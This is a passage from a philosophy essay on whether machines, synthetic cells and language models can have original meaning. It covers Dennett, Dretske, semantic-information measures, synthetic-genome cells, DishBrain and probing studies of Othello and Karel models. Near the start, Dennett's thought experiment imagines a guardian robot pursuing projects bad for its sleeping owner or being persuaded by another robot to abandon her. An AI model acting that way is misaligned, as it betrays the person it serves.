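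Dennett's opponents, including Searle, Dretske and the philosophers Jerry Fodor and Saul Kripke, can accept all this. They think such a device has only derived meaning, so we can describe it in whatever way is convenient. Dennett's other example is a stronger challenge to their view.

A woman wants to see the 25th century, so she plans to hibernate in a capsule until 2401. She can't rely on her descendants to look after it. She could install it somewhere with plenty of water and sunlight, but it couldn't move if someone decided to build a motorway there. So she puts the capsule inside a giant robot that can find energy and avoid danger. Because she will be asleep, the robot has to make its own plans, learn from its mistakes and decide whether to cooperate with other robots that carry sleepers of their own. Some of its projects might last a century, and some might be bad for her. Another robot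 might persuade it to abandon its mission.

If no artefact can have original meaning, the robot's plans and discoveries have only the meaning they derive from its job of protecting her. Dennett then points out that if the robot's origin makes its meanings derived, ours are derived too. The biologist Richard Dawkins described living things as "survival machines" that carry genes into the future. On that picture, our brains exist because they helped to preserve genes, which can't plan for themselves. We can also pursue goals that are bad for our genes, much as the robot can abandon the sleeper.

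Dennett accepts this conclusion. In his view, human meaning derives from natural selection, which has no foresight and represents nothing. He also uses this to end the regress of interpreters. Natural selection shaped brains without interpreting anything, so no earlier thinker had to supply the meaning. He writes that a shopping list in the head has no more intrinsic meaning than one on paper.

Dennett also concludes that meaning is sometimes indeterminate. Frogs snap at small dark moving things, which in a pond are usually flies, but a frog will also swallow a lead pellet tossed at it. In that case, the signal from the frog's eye was false if it means "fly", but if it means "small dark moving thing", the signal was true and the error happened later. *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* calls this indeterminacy a prominent objection to theories of meaning based on functions. Dennett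 thinks there may be no further fact about what such a signal means, and he says the same about human thoughts.

People who believe that human meaning is original have several replies. Kripke, arguing on Wittgenstein's behalf but with some sympathy, appeals to self-knowledge. A designer's intentions determine what counts as a malfunction in a machine, but he suggests it would be bizarre if people had only indirect access to what they themselves mean by "plus". Dennett's story about a man called Jones makes this reply less persuasive. Jones is moved to a planet where "schmorses" look exactly like horses. When he sees one, he may feel perfectly sure of what he is thinking, but he can't tell from that feeling whether he has a false belief about a horse or a true one about a schmorse.

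Fodor tried to explain error without appealing to purposes or evolution. Suppose he sees a cow and says "horse". He makes this mistake only because the word is already connected to horses, but that connection doesn't depend on any mistakes about cows. Dennett replies that this doesn't show the word means "horse" rather than "horse or similar-looking animal". Even if Fodor's idea works, it doesn't obviously favour people over machines. An image classifier that labels some cows "horse" may do so only because its training connected the label to horses.

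Dretske's reply concedes the most to machines. He wrote to Dennett that "we could (logically) create an artifact that acquired original intentionality", though not one that had it when it was created. On his account, engineers assign the functions they build in, but a robot's states can acquire functions of their own as it learns from its surroundings.

Fodor objected that this requires an arbitrary moment at which learning stops and mistakes become possible. Dennett added that if learning can give a state its meaning during one lifetime, natural selection should be able to do so over many generations. A newly hatched cuckoo rolls the other eggs out of the nest without having learned to, and Dennett thought this behaviour has a meaning for the bird even though the bird has no idea what it is. Dretske was willing to deny that there are any innate beliefs or concepts.

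Dennett's comparison works well against anyone who thinks that a thing's meanings must be derived if something else produced it for its own benefit. It doesn't show that human meaning is derived in the sense that somebody assigned it, because natural selection isn't an agent. A defender of original meaning can say that evolution *caused* our thoughts to have meaning without *assigning* meaning to them. That is a good answer, but it makes origin much less important. If meaning can be original despite having an outside cause, the robot's builder might also have caused it to have meanings without assigning each of them, and anyone who says she didn't needs a reason other than the robot's origin.

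### Meaning as what a system needs in order to survive

Accounts based on history have an awkward consequence, which philosophers illustrate with Swampman, an exact physical copy of a person that comes into existence by chance. *Swampman, Etiology, and Content* lists Millikan, Papineau and Dretske among the targets of this example. Swampman walks and talks like the original, but he has no evolutionary history and hasn't learned anything, so on their accounts he starts out with no thoughts.

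Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, avoid the problem by ignoring history. On their definition, information that a system carries about its environment is semantic only if losing it would make the system less likely to keep existing. To identify such information, they imagine scrambling the correlation between the system and its surroundings, then check whether the system lasts as well as before.

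They give three examples. If someone swaps rocks between fields, the rocks are no more likely to crumble within a year, so any correlation they had with their old fields did almost nothing to preserve them. A hurricane moved to a different place is also about as likely to last the next hour, as long as the sea there is warm and the air is cool. But a bird that has hidden food and remembers where is more likely to die if it is moved to another forest.

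For the mathematics, let $X_0$ be the state of the system at the start and $Y_0$ the state of its environment. The mutual information between them, in bits, is

$$I(X_0;Y_0) = \sum_{x,y} p(x,y)\,\log_2 \frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}$$

It is zero when knowing one state tells you nothing about the other. Scrambling everything means replacing $p(x,y)$ with $p(x)\,p(y)$, which keeps the same states but pairs them at random. If $V$ is the system's viability at a later time $\tau$, the value of the information is

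$$\Delta V = V_{\text{actual}} - V_{\text{scrambled}}$$

Kolchinsky and Wolpert measure viability as negative entropy. An organism is alive in only a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements of its matter, so if its state is very uncertain, it is probably dead.

This shows how much the whole correlation is worth but not which part matters. So they also consider partial scrambling, in which a function $\phi$ lumps some states of the environment together and the system loses the ability to tell them apart. The amount of semantic information is the smallest amount of mutual information that leaves viability unchanged:

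$$S = \min_{\phi}\; I_{\phi}(X_0;Y_0) \quad \text{subject to} \quad V_{\phi} = V_{\text{actual}}$$

Their model of a food-seeking agent has five places in a row, and food is equally likely to be in any of them. The agent starts at place 3, knows where the food is and moves towards it. It eats as soon as it is within one place of the food, and it dies if it goes too long without eating.

1. The agent's knowledge picks out one of five equally likely places, so the mutual information is $\log_2 5 \approx 2.32$ bits.
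2. If we scramble everything, the agent heads for a random place. It still eats when the food is at 2, 3 or 4, because it starts close enough. When the food is at 1, it eats only if it happens to head for 1 or 2, and the same is true at the other end. It therefore starves in 6 of the 25 combinations.
3. If we scramble only the differences between places 2, 3 and 4, it never starves. The agent now needs to distinguish three cases, with probabilities 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2.
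4. The semantic information is $2 \times 0.2\log_2\frac{1}{0.2} + 0.6\log_2\frac{1}{0.6} \approx 1.37$ bits, about 60 percent of the total.

The model treats death as a state with 100 bits of entropy, since there are far more ways to be dead than alive, and full scrambling reduces viability by about 22 bits. Kolchinsky and Wolpert also tested an agent that moves away from food. It has the same 1.37 bits of semantic information, but their value is negative, about −13.7 bits, because the agent would do better without them. They treat negative value as their equivalent of misrepresentation. This seems different from an ordinary mistake. A bird that remembers its hiding places well but once goes to the wrong one has made an error, even though its memory is very valuable overall.

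Sowinski, Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues applied the method to a more realistic forager in *Semantic information in a model of resource gathering agents* (2023). Their simulated agent moves across a plane, burning fuel at a constant rate. It detects food within a distance $R$, turns towards it, and collects it once it is within a smaller distance $r$. The team added noise to the agent's sense of direction and measured how long it survived in 10,000 runs at each of 200 noise levels.

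A little noise barely affected the agent's expected lifetime, but beyond a certain level the lifetime dropped sharply. This is because an agent that sets off at a slightly wrong angle still passes close enough to collect the food. It starts to miss only when the possible error exceeds $\sin^{-1}(r/R)$, where $R$ is the distance at which it detects food and $r$ is the distance at which it can collect it. For example, an agent that detects food at two metres and collects it at one can be off by up to 30 degrees. Knowing the direction that precisely takes $\log_2 6 \approx 2.6$ bits, and more precision doesn't help. The threshold was the same for four search styles, including random walks.

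These results show that researchers can calculate semantic information in this sense, but also that the sense is narrow. Sowinski and colleagues found that where food is plentiful enough, an agent that moves fast enough is effectively immortal even if its sense of direction is completely random. By this measure, its perceptions of food would contain no semantic information. Yet a person with plenty of food still knows where it is, and most people understand many things, such as prime numbers and the plots of novels, that don't help keep them alive. Kolchinsky and Wolpert give a plausible account of how information can matter to a system, but it doesn't cover everything people mean by understanding.

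The choice of viability function also matters. Sowinski and colleagues say the system itself defines viability, whereas Kolchinsky and Wolpert say the scientist chooses the function, though they hope there may be an objective way to derive it. Both views are partly right, because the simulation determines how long the agent lasts, but the researchers chose to judge viability by how long it lasts.

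### A thermostat, a robot and a trained program

The three accounts lead to different conclusions about machines such as a thermostat, a robot that drives itself to a socket when its battery is low, and a program that learned to steer a simulated racing car by getting points for staying on the track.

| | Dretske | Millikan | Kolchinsky and Wolpert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Only an assigned function | Can be in error, but its function depends on people's purposes | Almost no semantic information |
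| Self-charging robot | Original meaning only in what it learns | As for the thermostat, plus anything it learns | Depends on whether a flat battery counts as ceasing to exist |
| Program trained by reward | Probably has original meaning | Probably has original meaning | None, unless its score decides whether it keeps running |

The thermostat is the weakest candidate. According to Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi, Dretske credited compasses and thermostats with original intentionality, presumably because a compass needle indicates north whatever anybody thinks. But he meant this as a simple ingredient for building minds, and a thermostat's reading counts as *wrong* only because people want the thermostat to track the temperature. Its information matters to the owner's survival, since scrambled readings might leave the owner cold, but the thermostat itself would usually last just as long.

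The robot does better, because it stops working if it can't find a socket. Kolchinsky and Wolpert allow that robots could be autonomous agents, meaning systems that actively maintain their own existence. If viability means continuing to operate, information about sockets is clearly semantic. But if it means keeping the body in a low-entropy state, which is the definition they choose, that information contributes very little to viability. A robot with a flat battery can sit unused for a year and work again when somebody charges it, while an animal that runs out of food soon dies and decays.

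The racing program fits Dretske's account best. Suppose that during training some internal pattern that occurs just before left-hand bends comes to cause left turns, because turning left there earned points. The engineers chose the points, but they didn't assign this pattern its job, and they may not even know that it exists. If the pattern occurs on a straight piece of track and the car swerves, the program has made an error by the standard of what the pattern became connected to steering *for*. (Language models raise further questions, because they learn from text.)

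Cárdenas-García would reject all three, because info-autopoiesis requires a living being with needs of its own. He could say that the thermostat serves the householder's need for warmth, that the robot's owner is the one who needs a charged robot, and that the points are just numbers.

His argument is strongest for the program. An engineer could change a plus to a minus, so that the program got points for leaving the track, and it would learn to crash just as readily. Crashing would be no worse for it than winning, whereas starvation is bad for a rat however anyone scores it. Dretske (1986), in *Minds, Machines and Meaning*, similarly holds that symbols are information in the true sense only if they are relevant to whatever is manipulating them, and that a computer's symbols aren't relevant to it.

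However, the change of sign affects what the program does about left-hand bends, and a pattern that indicates them could be useful for either purpose. Needs may explain why something matters to a system without explaining what its states are about, so Cárdenas-García's requirement is more convincing as an account of the first than of the second.

The robot is a harder case for him, because it does have to meet a condition to keep going. He could say that this isn't a bodily need, since an animal uses food to rebuild itself and the robot only uses up electricity. He can't rule the robot out just because it survives being switched off, since he grants semantic information to dormant bacterial spores. The difference would have to be that living bodies make and repair their own parts.

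That would be a real difference between organisms and the robot, and it would give Cárdenas-García the testable feature his theory lacks. But it would exclude machines only until somebody built one that maintained itself in the same way. Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest that a system needs a high level of semantic information to be alive, whereas he holds that it has to be alive to have any. If he answers that maintaining itself isn't enough and a system must be alive, the hardest cases for him are living things that people have made or altered.

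## Living things made or altered by people

A border collie crouches and stares at sheep because generations of shepherds bred from the dogs that did this best. In Cárdenas-García's terms, the shepherds put order into the world, so the collie ought to count as syntactic information. But the dog also gets hungry, begs at the table and learns which cupboard its food comes from, so if any nonhuman animal produces semantic information, a dog does.

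Shepherds made the collie by choosing which dogs would mate and leaving the rest to the dogs' bodies, which isn't how engineers make a computer. Gene editing goes a little further, because a technician changes the DNA directly. For example, breeders have produced pigs that lack part of one gene, so that a common virus can't infect their cells. But the edit affects a tiny fraction of the genome, and the piglets still grow inside a sow and want milk after birth.

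Cárdenas-García could say that people add only a little syntactic order to these animals, which could already produce meaning without it. That is a good answer when the human contribution is small, but biologists have been contributing more and more, so it helps to identify which parts of each organism people made.

### Cells with manufactured DNA

In 2010 a team at the J. Craig Venter Institute in the United States replaced all the DNA in a bacterium. Gibson, Glass and colleagues (2010), in *Creation of a Bacterial Cell Controlled by a Chemically Synthesized Genome*, describe how they did it:

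1. They started with a computer file of the genome of *Mycoplasma mycoides*, a natural bacterium, and made a few changes to it.
2. A company manufactured the DNA in 1,078 pieces, most of them 1,080 letters long, with overlapping ends.
3. Yeast cells joined the pieces in three rounds, first into lengths of about 10,000 letters, then 100,000, then the whole genome of 1,077,947.
4. The team put this genome into cells of a related species, *M. capricolum*, and used an antibiotic to kill the cells that hadn't taken it up.

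The survivors grew, divided and made the proteins of *M. mycoides*. The team sequenced the DNA of one colony and found none that they could identify as belonging to *M. capricolum*.

Gibson and colleagues called this a "synthetic cell", although they acknowledged that the cytoplasm, the material inside the cell, was natural. They argued that this borrowed material soon disappears as the cell divides. A cell of this kind contains about 300,000 protein molecules, which are shared among its descendants. Twenty divisions produce $2^{20}$, or about a million, descendants, so there is less than one original molecule for each. A colony on a plate takes more than 30 divisions to form, by which time the proteins in practically every cell have been made using the manufactured DNA.

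Even after this dilution, the cells still owe part of their origin to nature. The new DNA could do nothing until the old cell's enzymes copied it into RNA and the cell's ribosomes began using that RNA to build proteins. The team had also copied nearly all of the sequence from a living species, and biologists didn't know what some of its genes did.

Still, this cell poses a problem for the Central Dogma of Information. When Cárdenas-García compared a cell to a person, he matched DNA with info-autopoiesis, the process that makes meaning, and protein with syntactic information. People manufactured this cell's DNA, while its first proteins came from nature, so by his comparison people made the part that produces meaning. He could reply that the old cell interpreted the new DNA, which is more accurate biology, but then he would have to give up the comparison.

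The genome also contains two very different kinds of human-made order. The team added four "watermarks", each more than a thousand letters long, that encode identifying messages and sit where they were unlikely to affect the cell. Their meaning is derived, since no one can understand them without the key. The cell needs another sequence, the gene *dnaA*, to copy its chromosome. An early version of this gene was missing one letter, which delayed the project for weeks because no cell could survive with the error. The watermarks and *dnaA* came from the same computer file and manufacturing process, but only *dnaA* makes any difference to the bacterium. Knowing that people made a sequence therefore doesn't tell us whether it matters to the cell.

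Later work gave people more control over what a genome contained. *Robust and highly efficient transformation method for a minimal mycoplasma cell* describes the minimal cell JCVI-syn3.0, which has a genome of about 531,000 letters and only 473 genes. It is still a stripped-down *M. mycoides* and not a new design.

In March 2026 the same institute put a synthetic genome into dead cells. In *Selection-free whole genome transplantation revives dead microbes*, Seidel, Assad-Garcia and colleagues (2026) treated *M. capricolum* with mitomycin C, a chemical that links the two strands of DNA together so the cell can't copy them. About 7,200 out of 10 billion cells could still reproduce afterwards, yet the team got an average of 25 successful transplants from each batch, compared with 68 with untreated cells.

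If all the transplants had come from the few survivors, those survivors would have had to be about 500,000 times better than ordinary cells at accepting a genome. To check this, the team gave identically treated cells a small ring of DNA that only a functioning cell can copy. None took it up successfully, which suggests that the new genomes had gone into the dead cells.

Seidel and colleagues call the result the first living synthetic bacterial cell constructed from non-living parts. This claim depends on counting a cell as dead if it can't reproduce, but mules can't reproduce either, and they are alive. The treatment deliberately spared the membrane, the metabolism and the machinery for making proteins, so the parts included nearly everything in a bacterium except usable DNA.

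### A cell assembled from a list of ingredients

In July 2026, Kate Adamala, Aaron Engelhart and their teams announced SpudCell, which they built without starting from an existing cell. According to the University of Minnesota's *World's first synthetic cell with a complete life cycle* (2026), its genome has 90,000 letters on seven rings of DNA. The researchers put these rings inside a bubble of fatty membrane, together with a commercial set of 36 enzymes that read DNA and make proteins.

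Quanta Magazine's *For the First Time, a Cell Built From Scratch Grows and Divides* describes how the cell, called SpudCell, feeds and divides. The researchers supply feeder bubbles containing sugar, lipids, enzymes and ribosomes. A protein in SpudCell's membrane makes it fuse with any feeder bubble that bumps into it, so it grows and takes in the supplies. To divide, it gathers so many proteins on its surface that the membrane bends and splits.

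SpudCell copies its own DNA, which contains the instructions for the proteins that let the cell feed and divide. But its ribosomes come from the bacterium *E. coli*, and it can't make more. It falters after about five divisions. Scientific American's *Did scientists just create synthetic life?* reports that only about 30 percent of the cells have inherited all seven rings of DNA by then.

The team also tested a variant that made more of the fusion protein. The variant grew faster and outcompeted the original within five generations. This was selection, but the researchers had introduced the variation themselves, because the enzyme that copies SpudCell's DNA makes too few mistakes to supply useful mutations.

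| | DNA | Ribosomes | Membrane | Keeps itself going? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic-genome cell (2010) | Manufactured, closely copied from nature | From a living bacterium | From a living bacterium | Yes |
| Revived cell (2026) | The same synthetic genome | From a killed bacterium | From a killed bacterium | Yes |
| SpudCell (2026) | Genes borrowed from viruses and bacteria | Extracted from *E. coli* | Assembled in the laboratory | No |

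"They're cells but they're not alive," Adamala said of SpudCells in the Science News article *No, SpudCells aren’t alive*. Cárdenas-García can therefore deny that SpudCell has semantic information, and there is a good reason to agree with him. SpudCell fuses with a feeder bubble whenever they collide, whether or not it is short of supplies. Unlike the hungry animal in his control circuit, it can't adjust what it does to what it needs. The same reason would apply if SpudCell had grown in a pond, so it doesn't matter that people made it.

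### Neurons that play Pong

Brain cells on a chip raise the question in another form, because the cells are natural and almost everything around them is artificial. In *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience*, Kagan and colleagues (2022) described a system called DishBrain, which connected cultured neurons to a simplified version of Pong, the arcade game where players hit a ball with a paddle. Each chip held roughly a million cells, according to *Playing Brains* (2023). Some came from mouse embryos and others from human stem cells.

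Electrodes stimulated one area of the culture to indicate where the ball was, and software moved the paddle according to the activity in another area. The culture received a regular, predictable stimulus when the paddle hit the ball and an unpredictable one when it missed. The team based this feedback on the free energy principle, a theory according to which brains act to make their sensory input more predictable.

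The cultures' play improved within five minutes. Controls were needed because any active culture will move the paddle and sometimes hit the ball. The team didn't see the same learning in control conditions, and further experiments showed that the learning depended on structured feedback about what the culture had just done.

*Dynamic Network Plasticity and Sample Efficiency in Biological Neural Cultures* (2025), a follow-up to the DishBrain experiments, compared the cultures with deep reinforcement learning programs, in which an artificial neural network learns from rewards. The cultures did better when the programs were limited to the same amount of practice. This result concerns how quickly each learns, since such programs can play Pong far better after enough games.

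Researchers disagree about what to call the cultures' behavior. The 2022 title uses the word "sentience", by which Kagan and colleagues meant responding to sensory input through internal processes that adapt. Most people use the word to mean feeling, and the experiment did not test whether the cultures felt anything. In 2023, neuroscientists led by Fuat Balcı published a response in the same journal objecting to the claims of sentience and intelligence. The 2022 abstract's phrase "apparent learning" is easier to defend.

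Its other phrase, "goal-directed", is harder to judge. The cultures may have been trying, in some minimal sense, to avoid unpredictable input. Or random stimulation may have disrupted the patterns of activity that came before a miss, while regular stimulation left the patterns before a hit intact. Either could make the paddle hit more often, but only the first sounds like having a goal.

Cárdenas-García's theory requires semantic information to serve a need, and it isn't clear what need the game served. The cultures got their nutrients from the laboratory however well they played, much as the racing program had nothing at stake in its points. If the neurons' learning produced semantic information anyway, the program's lack of a stake doesn't rule out semantic information in the program. If it didn't, living matter can learn to do something without having semantic information about it.

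He might say that predictable input is itself a need of neurons. That would fit the theory behind the experiment, but it would also make needs much easier to build. Engineers routinely train programs to make their input more predictable, or at least to predict it better, so he would have to explain why predictability is a need for neurons but an arbitrary target for programs.

### What it costs to say that people only rearranged life

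The obvious defence against all these cases is that nobody created the ability to make meaning, because each result inherited it from something already alive. Shepherds bred dogs from other dogs, the Venter Institute put new DNA into an existing cell, and Kagan's team moved neurons onto a chip. Cárdenas-García has already used this kind of defence for assemblies of living cells that could replicate.

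This is historically correct, but people only ever rearrange what already exists. A toolmaker rearranges stone to make an axe, and a chip factory rearranges silicon, copper and a few other materials. In this respect, the edited pig differs from the computer only because the pig's materials were alive.

He therefore has to distinguish living things from non-living things, whether or not people made them. The comparison with King Midas was supposed to show that human making itself leaves everything syntactic, and that computers lack meaning because people make them. With the exceptions, the argument becomes that computers lack meaning because they aren't alive. That might be true, but it repeats premise 1, the claim that only living things have information, and the premise about human making no longer supports it.

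A less drastic answer would divide each case into parts, counting the watermarks and the chip as syntactic but not the living cell. This fits the Pong experiment fairly well, because a pulse at a given electrode stood for the ball's position only because an engineer decided that it would, whatever the neurons did with it. It fits the synthetic genome less well. After 30 cell divisions, the manufactured DNA has specified all the cell's proteins, and nobody can remove the human contribution without killing the bacterium.

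### What would refute the claim about chemistry

Cárdenas-García also holds that people will never produce life by chemistry. Cárdenas-García and Miller cite two studies as examples of efforts that are bound to fail: Stanley Miller's 1953 experiment, which produced amino acids under conditions meant to resemble the early earth, and a 2021 study of the glassware's role in that experiment. Neither study was an attempt to build a cell, so they provide little evidence about whether anyone could.

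Researchers would clearly refute the claim if they assembled a cell from molecules no organism had made, and it then lived on simple nutrients, built all its own parts, kept dividing and evolved through its own mutations. A cell assembled from purified bacterial parts would be a weaker result, since he could still call it rearranged life. But a ribosome in a test tube is no more alive than wool from a sheep, and if none of the parts are alive and the assembled cell is, somebody has produced life by putting non-living things together. If the cell also made all its own parts, repeated division would dilute away the borrowed ones, as happened to the old proteins in 2010.

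Mottaghi and Maerkl (2026), in *PURE makes PURE*, used a standard kit of purified components that makes proteins outside cells to produce all 36 of the kit's own proteins other than those in ribosomes. The new proteins worked, but a reaction that started with 350 micrograms of the 36 proteins yielded only 28 micrograms of new ones, or 8 percent. To keep itself going, the kit would have to make more than twelve times as much, and the experiment relied on ready-made ribosomes.

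Ribosomes are probably the hardest part, since a bacterial ribosome consists of three strands of RNA and more than 50 proteins. *Single-step in vitro reconstitution of the Escherichia coli ribosome* (2026) describes a one-step method for assembling one in a test tube. The method does not provide a system that makes every piece from its own genes and assembles them unaided. *Autonomous Biogenesis of Early and Late Assembly Intermediates* (2026) reports partial success at this with the larger of the ribosome's two subunits.

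Sijbren Otto, a chemist who works on the same problem, told Quanta Magazine that the field was "getting quite close" to making a living thing from dead components. The bioengineer Michael Jewett told Scientific American that "we're pretty far away" from something fully self-replicating. The biophysicist Cees Dekker had technical questions about how robust SpudCell's results were, according to Live Science's *Scientists just created the most lifelike cell ever made in a lab*. The known obstacles are formidable, but they concern yields, assembly and the sharing out of DNA, and none of them looks like evidence that chemistry could never make a living thing from dead components.

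The philosopher John Dupré thinks success would mean less. In Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Say They’ve Made Cells That Feed, Grow and Reproduce*, he says it might refute people who think an immaterial substance brings matter to life, but that almost no scientist believes this now. Cárdenas-García doesn't appeal to such a substance, but he predicts that the attempt must fail, so success would count against his view more than against most.

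### Whether a made cell would matter for computers

If somebody built such a cell, it would have semantic information by Cárdenas-García's standards, since he attributes this even to bacterial spores. The fact that people make computers would then be no reason to deny that computers have meanings of their own.

It also wouldn't be a reason to think that computers do have them. The cell would repair itself and take in food, and running a different program doesn't make a computer do either. The cell would be consistent with Searle's view, because he always accepted that people might build a thinking machine with the right causal powers. It would also be consistent with the view that meaning requires a metabolism, and someone who holds that view would still say that a data centre doesn't have one.

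Even if every attempt to build a cell failed, that would not support the case against computers. The failures might show that ribosomes are too hard to make, which has no obvious connection with whether a machine can understand a sentence. To connect the two, Cárdenas-García would need to explain what a metabolism contributes to understanding besides giving an organism needs.

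## What language models learn from text alone

A language model has no metabolism, and in its simplest form it has no senses. Developers split a large body of text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and train a neural network to predict each token from the ones before it. The network turns every token into a vector (a long list of numbers) and passes the vectors through layers that combine and change them. The last layer gives a probability for each possible next token. Training then adjusts the network slightly to make the correct token more probable in that context.

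This procedure never shows the network what the words stand for, so language models are a good test of the claim behind Harnad's Chinese dictionary, that nobody could learn what symbols mean from symbols alone. If he was right, these networks should lack knowledge of what words mean, and researchers can look for evidence of this both in what the models write and in the numbers inside them.

### The octopus on the telegraph line

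The computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller gave the claim a new form in a 2020 thought experiment. Two English speakers are stranded on neighbouring islands and talk by telegraph through an undersea cable. A superintelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it learns the statistical patterns in the signals well enough to cut the cable and answer both people itself.

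Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation between expressions and what speakers intend to communicate with them. The octopus has only the expressions, so they thought its use of language would "eventually diverge" from that of someone who has both. They expected it to fail, for example, when an islander asked how to build a coconut catapult, because it has never come across a coconut.

Coelho Mollo and Millière point out in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) that language models were already giving plausible answers to such questions. They retell the story with an octopus that imitates so well that the islanders may never notice the switch. Many people still feel that its signals mean nothing to it. But this version predicts no mistakes, so nobody can test it by asking a model questions.

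Researchers can test the related claim that language models learn only "surface statistics", meaning a long list of correlations between tokens. If the claim is true, a model should contain nothing that corresponds to the situation the text is about. Commercial chatbots are poor subjects for this test because their training text describes almost everything, many of them also train on images, and people have rated their answers. The cleanest experiments use small networks and artificial text about a world that the researchers know completely.

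### A game board that nobody described

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a network on transcripts of Othello, a two-player game on an 8 by 8 board. Players take turns placing a disc so that it traps some of the opponent's discs in a line between two of their own, and the trapped discs change colour. A transcript lists only the squares where the players put their discs. The network's vocabulary has 60 words, one for each square except the middle four, which are filled from the start.

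A list of Othello moves doesn't record which discs change colour. Suppose Black opens with C5. The white disc on D5 is now between two black ones, so it turns black. White then plays C4, which traps the black disc on D4 and turns it white. The transcript so far is "C5, C4". It includes neither D5 nor D4, and the model's vocabulary has no words for those squares, but you need to know the colours of the discs on them to work out which moves are legal next.

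The team gave the network no rules and no information that the words stood for squares or that C4 was next to C5. After the network trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was illegal 0.01 percent of the time, compared with 93 percent before training. To check that it hadn't just memorised games, the team trained another copy without games that opened with C5, which removed a quarter of the possible games. This copy's error rate was still only 0.02 percent on games that weren't in its training data.

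To find out how the network did this, Li and colleagues used probes, which are small models trained to detect a given fact from a network's internal activity. They ran the network on partial games, recorded the vectors in each layer, and trained a probe to predict from them whether a given square was empty, black or white. A linear probe can only add up the numbers in the vector with fixed weights. A nonlinear probe is itself a small neural network and can find more complicated patterns. The table gives the percentage of squares each probe got wrong, using the best layer.

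| Network | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26.7 | 25.4 |
| Trained on championship games | 23.6 | 9.4 |
| Trained on random legal games | 20.4 | 1.7 |

The untrained network is an important control because even random vectors preserve some information about the moves, so a powerful probe might have computed the board by itself. With the untrained network, however, the probe got a quarter of the squares wrong.

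But a successful probe shows only that the information is there. The wear on a piano's keys carries information about what its owner likes to play, and the piano makes no use of it. In the same way, a network's vectors could contain the whole board while its predictions depended on something else. To find out whether they depend on the board, someone has to change the vectors and see what happens. Li and colleagues did this in four steps:

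1. They gave the network a partial game and used the probe to read the board from its vectors.
2. They chose one square and adjusted the vectors little by little until the probe reported a different colour there.
3. They repeated the adjustment in the later layers, because those layers otherwise tended to restore the original board.
4. They compared the network's predictions with the moves that would be legal on the altered board.

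The predictions matched the altered board almost perfectly. Across 1,000 positions that could occur in a real game, they averaged 0.12 errors, counting both illegal moves and missing legal ones, compared with 2.68 without the adjustment. Across another 1,000 positions that no legal game can reach, the adjustment reduced the average from 2.59 errors to 0.06. No training game could have included those positions, so a list of remembered correlations is a poor explanation for the predictions.

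Researchers call an internal pattern like this a world model, which *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) describes as a mapping of a world that ideally preserves its structure.

Linear probes had done badly in the original experiment. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) examined the same trained network and found that a linear probe could read the board if it looked for "mine" and "yours" instead of "black" and "white". These labels fit the network's task, because it predicts moves for each player in turn, and a move's legality depends on which discs belong to the player whose turn it is. A probe may therefore fail even when the network represents the right information, because the researchers looked for it in the wrong terms.

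### Commands whose effects the model never saw

A sceptic could still suspect that the interpretation happens in the probes rather than in the model. Jin and Rinard (2023) designed a control for this in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*. They used Karel, a teaching language whose programs steer a robot around a grid. Each of their 500,000 training texts contained five pairs of grids, followed by a program that turned the first grid of every pair into the second. None of the texts showed where the robot was partway through a program.

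The trained model wrote a correct program for 92.4 percent of new tasks. It seems to have learned the form of programs first. Its programs became much more varied in the third quarter of training, but only about 25 percent of them were correct by the end of that quarter. The rest of the improvement came in the last quarter, when the variety hardly changed.

Jin and Rinard then trained probes to read three facts from the model's vectors as it wrote each command: where the robot would be at that point, which way it would be facing, and whether an obstacle would be in front of it. The probes did fairly well, but the vectors may have recorded only the commands so far, and the probes, which were trained on the right answers, may have learned to work out their effects.

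To test this, they kept the programs and the vectors but changed what the commands meant. Under the "flip" rules, left and right are swapped. Under the "adversarial" rules, every command has a different effect, so that "turn right" moves the robot forward and "move" turns it left. They then trained new probes to read the robot's new path from the old vectors. The second column of the table shows what happens to a robot that starts facing north and receives the commands "turn right" and "move". The other columns give the probes' scores, which combine their accuracy on the three facts.

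| Rules | Result | Linear probe | One-layer network | Two-layer network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | One square east, facing east | 63.2 | 79.1 | 82.3 |
| Flip | One square west, facing west | 57.3 | 76.7 | 80.6 |
| Adversarial | One square north, facing west | 53.1 | 66.7 | 76.1 |

If the vectors contained only a list of commands, all three sets of rules should have been about equally easy to learn, because each assigns effects to the same five commands. But the probes did best with the original rules, which suggests that the model already tracked what the commands do. The small drop under the flip rules fits this explanation, since a mirror image of the robot's path is easy to work out from the path itself. However, the two-layer probe still scored 76.1 under the adversarial rules, so a powerful probe can evidently do much of the interpreting itself.

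Jin and Rinard also report that the vectors contain information about commands the model hasn't written yet, but the evidence for this is weaker. Guessing that the next command will change nothing scores 83.9, better than any of their probes. Two commands ahead, only the two-layer probe beat that guess, by 77.3 to 75.6.

Their control addresses the worry that the probe, rather than the model, worked out the information, but it doesn't show that the model used the information to write its programs. To show that, they would have had to edit the vectors, as Li and colleagues did. They do have indirect evidence that the model used it, because the probes' scores and the share of correct programs rose closely together in the second half of training.

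Bender and Koller accepted that a learner could get meaning from programs that come with tests, but only if its developers had equipped it to recognise and interpret the tests. Jin and Rinard's model wasn't equipped to do this and only predicted the next token, so the restriction seems to be wrong.

The result doesn't carry over easily to words for physical things such as coconuts, though. The meaning of a Karel command is its effect on the grid, and the training texts included the grids as rows of tokens, so the model could learn this kind of meaning from text alone. Similarly, the 20 million Othello games involved no physical discs, because a program generated them by choosing legal moves at random.

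### Predicting planets without gravity

Planets are a harder case, because the law that governs them is much less obvious from the data than the rules of Othello. Johannes Kepler found in the 17th century that planets move in ellipses, which was enough to predict where they would be. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a force that depends on the two masses and the distance between them:

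$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

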